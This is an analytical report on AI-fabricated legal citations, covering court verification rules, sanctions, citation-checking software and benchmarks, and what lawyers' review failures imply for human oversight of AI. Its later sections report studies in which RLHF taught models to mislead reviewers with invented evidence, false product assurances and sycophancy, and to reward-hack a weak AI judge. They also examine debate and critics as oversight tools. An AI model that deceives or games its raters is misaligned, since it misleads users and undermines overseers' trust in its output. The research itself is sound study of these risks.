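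Under Florida's rule, signers have long represented that there are good grounds for a document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise about authorities has no such qualification, so a lawyer who checked carefully but missed a fake case would still have made a false representation, though penalties are at the court's discretion. The rule leaves unclear whether "accurately cited" means only that the name, volume and page are right, or also that the case supports the point.

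Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify AI-produced citations, authorities and evidence. Filers who ignore the rule risk losing their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

In November 2026 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit announced that filers must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, if a filer violates the rule, the court can strike the document, treat the affected argument as waived, or dismiss the appeal, as well as order payments (Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A certificate that covers authorities and quotations can still leave errors in how a filing describes cases. In *Farris*, checking the quotations would have exposed the three false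 ones, but a lawyer could still have misdescribed the holdings of *Washington* and *Anthony*.

These rules don't shorten a check, but they make clear that the person who files a document must do the checking, rather than leaving it to the opposing lawyers and the judge.

### Evidence that sanctions change behavior

The evidence that sanctions prevent errors is weak and partly contradictory. Liu and colleagues found that the number of known filings with fabricated citations was growing every year, and quote a court that increased its penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". But Henderson reports that Charlotin found a worldwide decrease in cases this year and attributes it to greater awareness and better models.

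A fall in the yearly total is unlikely, because more than half of the 2,203 cases that Demir counted in Charlotin's own database in October 2026 were from that year. The pace could still have slowed within the year. Either trend would be poor evidence about the effect of sanctions, because AI use, the models and the number of people looking for errors all changed at the same time.

Fines alone give lawyers little reason to do a full check. If a lawyer's time is worth an illustrative $300 an hour, finding one error costs $2,000 when 1.5% of claims contain an error. The median financial penalty in Vaquill's count was $3,000. If one in twenty missed errors is exposed and each exposed error leads to a $3,000 fine, the average fine per missed error is $150. Most of the cases Vaquill counted, however, led to no financial penalty.

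A ten-second search for a citation, by contrast, costs less than a dollar at the same hourly rate, so even a small risk of a fine could justify it. Fines could therefore reduce citations to invented cases without much reducing misdescriptions of real ones. Lawyers also have reasons to check that this calculation omits, including their clients' interests, their reputations, their licenses and their fees (Howe lost his entire fee for the appeal).

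Until June 2026, some Florida circuits had disclosure and certification rules and others did not. Researchers could test the rules' effect by comparing how often false citations appeared in filings from the two groups, before and after the local rules took effect. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Looking up citations and matching quotations

Software can check whether a case exists by searching for its citation in a database. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers this for free on its website CourtListener. Hicks explains that users can look up one citation at a time, and developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A good lookup must also compare the case names, because an AI tool may attach a real citation to the wrong case.

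But real cases can be missing from the database. The older briefs that Liu and colleagues collected averaged about nine citations that CourtListener lacked, mostly identifiers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis. The researchers also tested whether AI agents would mistake such missing citations for fabrications. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 more often looked for the case elsewhere before deciding.

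The cost of a full check therefore includes access to a complete database. Commercial services charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. Canada has a free public database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so a tribunal there could reasonably expect people to check a case with "a simple search on CanLII".

Once software has the opinion, it can search the text for the quoted words. This exact comparison needs no legal judgment, although the program has to allow for brackets and omitted words. Liu and colleagues tested AI agents on quotations in which they had replaced one or two words with synonyms. GPT-5 caught 95.2% of these, but some weaker models caught only about half.

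Quotation matching fails when the text is unavailable. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. A quotation that matches perfectly can also mislead, as with the description of a struck-down law in *Byrd*.

### Citators

Software can use a citator to check whether a case is still good law, but KeyCite and Shepard's require paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free alternative and testing it on examples of good and bad law compiled with more than 80 volunteer experts.

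A citator can miss outdated law in a case that no court has overturned, such as *Reynolds*. Neither of the two recent tests of citation checkers, one by Liu and colleagues and one by Verma, measured how often citators miss an overruling.

### Models that judge whether a source supports a claim

The slowest part of a cite-check is comparing a statement with its source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. Verma gave each model a passage and the text the passage cited, limited to the cited page if the citation gave one, and asked whether the text supported the passage.

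Verma left some citations unchanged and replaced others with an unrelated case, a case cited elsewhere in the same document, or a different page of the correct case. Three legal analysts reviewed a small sample without seeing the expected answers and agreed with those answers 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the "errors" may have been acceptable citations.

All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases. When the replacement came from the same court opinion, and so was often on a related subject, they caught 74% to 93%. They did worst on wrong pages, catching 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

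In one example, a court opinion quoted a decision involving Donald Trump's casino company for the principle that statements "must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation and attributed an invented sentence to that page. About two-thirds of the missed wrong-page errors that Verma examined came with a false explanation of this kind. A lawyer who read the explanation instead of the page would have been wrongly reassured that the citation was correct.

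A wrong page number is usually less harmful than a wrong holding, because the case may support the statement elsewhere. But checking page numbers is a good test of whether a model compares the text with the claim or only recognizes the subject. A simple text search could have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page number for a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time.

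Verma then told the models to check the page more strictly, and they caught more errors but also rejected more good citations. The table applies the results for wrong pages in briefs to a hypothetical set of 1,000 citations, 20 of them unsupported. It assumes that a lawyer spends six minutes on each citation they read and always judges it correctly.

| Citations the lawyer reads | Unsupported citations found, of 20 | Good citations flagged, of 980 | Lawyer's time |
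| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 20 | None | 100 hours |
| Those flagged by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 53 | 6 hours |
| Those flagged by Claude Opus 4.6, stricter prompt | 15 | 70 | 9 hours |
| Those flagged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 117 | 13 hours |
| Those flagged by GPT-5.4 with reasoning, stricter prompt | 18 | 207 | 22 hours |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the lawyer would find 17 of the 20 errors in about an eighth of the time. This would save a lot of time on internal work or on checking an opponent's brief. It would not satisfy the duty in *Farris*, because the lawyer would not have examined most of the citations. For a court filing, the flags are more useful for deciding what to read first.

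The agents that Liu and colleagues tested had a harder task because they had to find the sources themselves. Recall is the share of planted errors that an agent found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 found more errors, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Half of the test excerpts contained a planted error. Errors are probably much rarer in ordinary filings, and if so, an even larger share of its flags there would be false alarms. GPT-5 caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

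Agents also need a lot of computing to check a long document. GPT-5 averaged 15 steps per excerpt, although the typical excerpt had only two citations, and it ran out of its 30 allowed steps on 29.5% of excerpts. One brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any in these two studies and may do considerably better.

Faster checkers are available, but there is less evidence about them. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes free software that takes about eight minutes per document to check whether citations are authentic and support the document. The developers tested it on 26 filings known to contain false citations, but the announcement doesn't report how many false citations it found or how many valid ones it flagged. Neither Verma nor Liu and colleagues tested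 the checkers sold by Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* cites a 2025 study in which 85% of the public defenders interviewed doubted that AI could reliably verify research.

### Screening by courts

Courts could run these checks on every filing as it arrives. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents could help judges' law clerks screen documents. There is little public evidence that any court does this routinely.

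A clerk would still have to look up the about nine citations per brief that CourtListener lacks. That is much less work than looking up 86, but screening would miss most misdescribed holdings.

A court can also require the filer to supply copies of the cited authorities. When the judges in *Farris* became suspicious, they ordered Howe to provide a copy of each one from Westlaw or LexisNexis and explain any discrepancies. If courts required these copies with every brief, a lawyer would have to find each source before filing, but could still attach it without reading it. A clerk could search the copies for quotations without worrying about gaps in a free database.

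### The checks that still need a reader

Of the five checks in a full cite-check, confirming that a source exists now takes the least work, followed by comparing quotations. A lawyer with access to the full text can leave most of this work to software and look into the few items it can't match. Checking whether a case is still good law takes little work with a commercial citator unless there is a warning, in which case a lawyer has to read the later decision.

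Someone still has to read the case to decide whether it supports the statement and applies to the dispute. Models can flag the citations most likely to be wrong, but they miss too many errors to replace that reading. Verma's test also did not cover whether a decision binds the court or how closely its facts match those of the dispute, and a lawyer must know both to judge whether it applies.

Automating the three quicker checks therefore saves only a small part of the time. If they take one of the six minutes that a lawyer spends on each claim, even software that did all three perfectly and instantly would cut the time to check an 18-claim answer only from 108 minutes to 90.

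## What do lawyers' failures show about human oversight of AI?

Many plans for keeping AI systems under control rely on a person who reads the output and decides whether to accept it. Lawyers should be unusually good at this because they have years of training, can lose money or their license if they get it wrong, and can usually look up the answer. Errors still reach courts. Law is therefore a test of weak oversight, meaning supervision by people who cannot or do not reliably tell good output from bad. Reviewers with less training, less to lose, or no way to look up the answer may do worse than lawyers.

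Developers train language models partly on people's approval, so a model whose reviewers miss errors, as some lawyers have, could learn to persuade them instead of being right. Court cases can't show what a model learned in training, so the evidence for this comes from experiments outside law.

### How approval shapes a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose one answer correctly says that a court has not settled a question, and another states a clear rule and cites a real case that doesn't support it. A rater who doesn't open the case may well prefer the second answer.

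Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such choices make a model worse. In their idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers to a question are wrong but convincing, and these earn one point more than the correct answers. After training, their share is:

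*p* × *e*^*β* / (*p* × *e*^*β* + 1 − *p*)

If the share of wrong answers, *p*, starts at 10%, it rises to 23% when *β* is 1 and to 45% when *β* is 2. If correct answers earn the extra point instead, the same training cuts *p* to about 4% when *β* is 1 and 1.5% when *β* is 2. Training on approval can therefore make a model more or less truthful, depending on which answers raters favor.

A reward model can score correct answers higher on average even if raters prefer the wrong answer in most pairs. If the model fits the raters' choices well, the average log-odds of those choices determines which kind of answer scores higher, so a near-certain rejection counts for much more than a slight preference. For example, correct answers would still score higher on average if raters chose the wrong answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. In law, invented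 cases could lead to such near-certain rejections, because anyone who looks one up will reject it. But the more strongly training optimizes for the reward, the more it favors the highest-scoring answers, and these could include the few wrong ones that no rater caught.

### Experiments on persuasive errors

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on human reviewers. They trained one small model, based on Llama 2, to answer questions about long passages and another, DeepSeek-Coder, to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether an answer about a passage was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was right, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

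The table shows how often reviewers approved wrong answers. It covers only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

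Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The reviewers used the full three minutes on the passages and slightly more time than before on the programs, so they had not become lazier. The question-answering model invented evidence even before RLHF, but the evidence it invented afterward, such as fake statistics, was more convincing. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a reviewer thought to write.

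The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. In the passage task, the model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage, and the reward model received none of it, so it could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. After they fixed these problems in one of the three setups, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they did not repeat the tests on human reviewers. The original team replied that real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

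A lawyer who rates an answer without opening the cited case is in much the same position as that reward model. The experiment is therefore a reasonable warning about raters who skip the source, but it provides little evidence about raters who read it.

Later experiments also found that approval can rise while truthfulness falls. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants that could see each product's features when the customer could not. Another language model played the customer and rated the service before finding out what it had bought. As training continued, customer satisfaction rose, but the real benefit to the customer fell and eventually became negative. When the simulated customer learned the outcome before rating the service, the benefit rose instead.

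*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then looked at what one of these assistants told customers about the cheapest product. When the assistant had information that the product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product had the feature 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterward. When it had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also measured how likely the model considered each statement to be true, and concluded that RLHF had damaged its estimates of the truth less than its tendency to report them.

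In both experiments, a language model replaced the human raters during training. Shapira and colleagues instead tested public reward models on factual questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. On the other questions, corrections scored higher, and selecting the highest-scoring answers made the model less likely to agree with the user's error.

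Training on approval has also gone wrong in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more eager to please, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been restraining this behavior.

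Training a model to persuade can also reduce its accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. But some of these models were deliberately trained to persuade, so the result doesn't show that training on ordinary ratings would have the same effect.

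### Does this explain legal hallucinations?

In the 2024 audit of Lexis and Westlaw tools, most of the errors involved poor searches, inapplicable sources or faulty reasoning. Very few involved sycophancy, in which a tool tells users what they want to hear.

But sycophancy is only one possible effect of training on approval. When a search fails, a model can report that it found nothing or write a confident answer based on the wrong case, and raters who prefer definite answers would encourage the second response. Magesh and colleagues could not see how developers had trained the underlying models, and they note that legal AI vendors publish few details about those models. Their audit therefore can't show whether lawyers' ratings contributed to any error.

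The lawyers who miss errors in court filings may also not be the people whose approval is used to train the models. Many legal products run on models from general AI developers, whose raters may know little law. When a lawyer files a brief with a false citation, this affects the model's training only if the vendor collects that lawyer's feedback and trains on it. Court cases therefore show that lawyers missed errors, but not that those misses made any model worse.

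Another reason to doubt the argument about weak oversight is that GPT-4o cites invented cases much less often than GPT-3.5 did, even though OpenAI used human feedback to train both. Invented cases are easy to detect, however, so if the argument is right, we would still expect less trouble with them than with misdescribed holdings.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on lawyers' ratings. Both versions would answer the same questions from the same search results, and other lawyers would check the answers under a time limit. If training taught the model to persuade, they would accept a larger share of the trained version's wrong answers. If only the number of wrong answers changed, training would have affected the model's accuracy without making its mistakes harder to catch.

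### Reviewers who don't look and reviewers who can't tell

Howe could have found every error in the *Farris* brief by checking the quotations and reading two decisions. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion, which contained about 42 inaccuracies, also misquoted the U.S. Bankruptcy Code. The firm told the court that its lawyers had not followed its AI policies, according to Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. In most of the well-documented court cases, the lawyers similarly had the knowledge and means to find the errors, but they didn't open the source or they checked something else.

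Court cases probably overrepresent failures to catch invented cases, because those are the easiest errors to expose. Careful reviewers have struggled in other legal work too. The Labor Department's lawyers spent months on their survey of unemployment law and still missed real rules. Vals's graders had reference answers to rely on.

The two kinds of failure also need different solutions in AI training. If raters don't read the source, a developer can require them to, and can collect fewer but more careful ratings. That doesn't help much if raters would still misjudge the answer after reading everything available. They would need someone to point out the flaw, a way to break the problem into parts they can judge, or evidence of how the answer worked out in practice.

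A time limit can keep reviewers from finding errors they could otherwise find. In the passage task used by Wen and colleagues, the correct answers came from people with no time limit, but reviewers who had three minutes per answer approved many wrong ones, even though they were trying to get it right. A lawyer with an hour to check 86 citations has about 42 seconds for each, which is enough to look up a case but not to read it.

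"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Lawyers' failures are weak evidence about the hardest form of this problem, because the legal tools made mistakes that a competent lawyer could often confirm in minutes. A much more capable system might make an argument whose flaw no lawyer could see. *Farris* isn't evidence that people can't judge such a system, because Howe never made the comparison that would have tested his judgment.

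The cases show that making a qualified person responsible for checking doesn't ensure that the person checks. A developer who relies on human approval would need to measure how often reviewers catch planted errors, because their qualifications and signatures don't establish that rate.

### Who finds the errors

| Reviewer | Reason to look | Errors found | Errors missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
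| The lawyer who files the document | Professional duty, reputation, risk of a penalty | Rarely recorded | *Mata*, *Farris* |
| Another lawyer on the same side | The same, but may assume a colleague has checked | Rarely recorded | Sullivan & Cromwell, *Lacey* |
| The opposing lawyer | Can discredit the other side's argument | Sullivan & Cromwell, *Flycatcher* | *Noland*, the custody dispute over a dog |
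| The judge | Needs to decide the case correctly | *Farris*, *Lacey* | The trial judge in the custody dispute |

These cases can't show which reviewer catches the largest share of errors. Self-review and review within a firm look worse than they are, because the errors they correct never reach a court. Opponents and judges also see only the documents that earlier reviewers let through.

The Sullivan & Cromwell case is more informative because lawyers on both sides had the same motion, and only the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, caught the false citations. Its lawyers had not helped write the motion and stood to gain from finding fault with it. We can't tell from one case how much each advantage mattered, but the case shows that an opponent can catch errors that a second reviewer on the writer's own side missed.

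Opposing lawyers also have a motive to catch only the errors that hurt their own client, so they may ignore one that helps both sides. Much legal work has no opponent to check the citations. A client who receives wrong advice about a contract, for example, may not discover the mistake for years.

### From opposing lawyers to AI critics

AI debate adds an opponent to AI oversight. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which is right. In a simpler version, one system answers and another criticizes the answer. In both versions, the hope is that the judge will recognize a flaw once an opponent points it out, even if the judge could not have found it alone.

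*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

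*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. A lawyer reading an AI draft is in a similar position to the people with one adviser, since the draft presents one view and nobody argues against it.

The judges who read debates still chose the wrong one of two statements about 42% of the time. Carro and colleagues also conclude that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance.

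Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that an AI critic helps an AI judge only under certain conditions. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the weaker model in each pair as the judge. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how often it rejected right ones. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without checking them.

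Lawyers can make the same mistake, as the lawyer in *Campos* did when she dismissed her opponent's warning about fabricated cases. An opponent's objection is useful only if someone then opens the source. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This suggests that a legal tool could help a lawyer more by giving one well-chosen objection, with a link to the relevant passage, than by presenting a long exchange between two AI systems.

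Critics can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy eventually fell, as the argument about weak oversight predicts. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

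The critic could also mislead the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge favored long text. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but they acknowledge that the limit can stop a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Opposing lawyers also want to win, but they have a duty not to mislead the court, which can look up their sources.

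### When both sides use AI

An opponent adds less protection if both sides rely on AI systems that make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This was more common among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

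Suppose each side's AI system misses 20% of the errors in a brief. The share that both miss is:

*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Here *m* is the share of errors that each system misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, 4% of the errors get past both systems. If the correlation is 0.5, 12% do, and if it is 1, the second system catches nothing that the first one missed. These numbers are illustrative, since neither paper measured errors in legal briefs.

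Two AI systems can make the same error, so their agreement can be misleading. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models and exposed some of these errors by presenting each claim and its opposite, exactly one of which was true. A model that accepted both had to be wrong about one of them. A lawyer could similarly ask an AI checker in one conversation whether a case supports a statement, and in another whether it fails to support it. If the checker says yes both times, at least one reply is wrong, but it may still be wrong if it answers consistently.

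Opposing lawyers can open a published decision and show the judge what it says, an advantage that two debating AI systems may lack. The court could check Boies Schiller Flexner's objection without having to trust the firm's judgment over Sullivan & Cromwell's. Court cases therefore give the most support to using AI critics where a critic can point to evidence that the judge can check, and much less to debate on questions where the judge has only the two arguments to go on.
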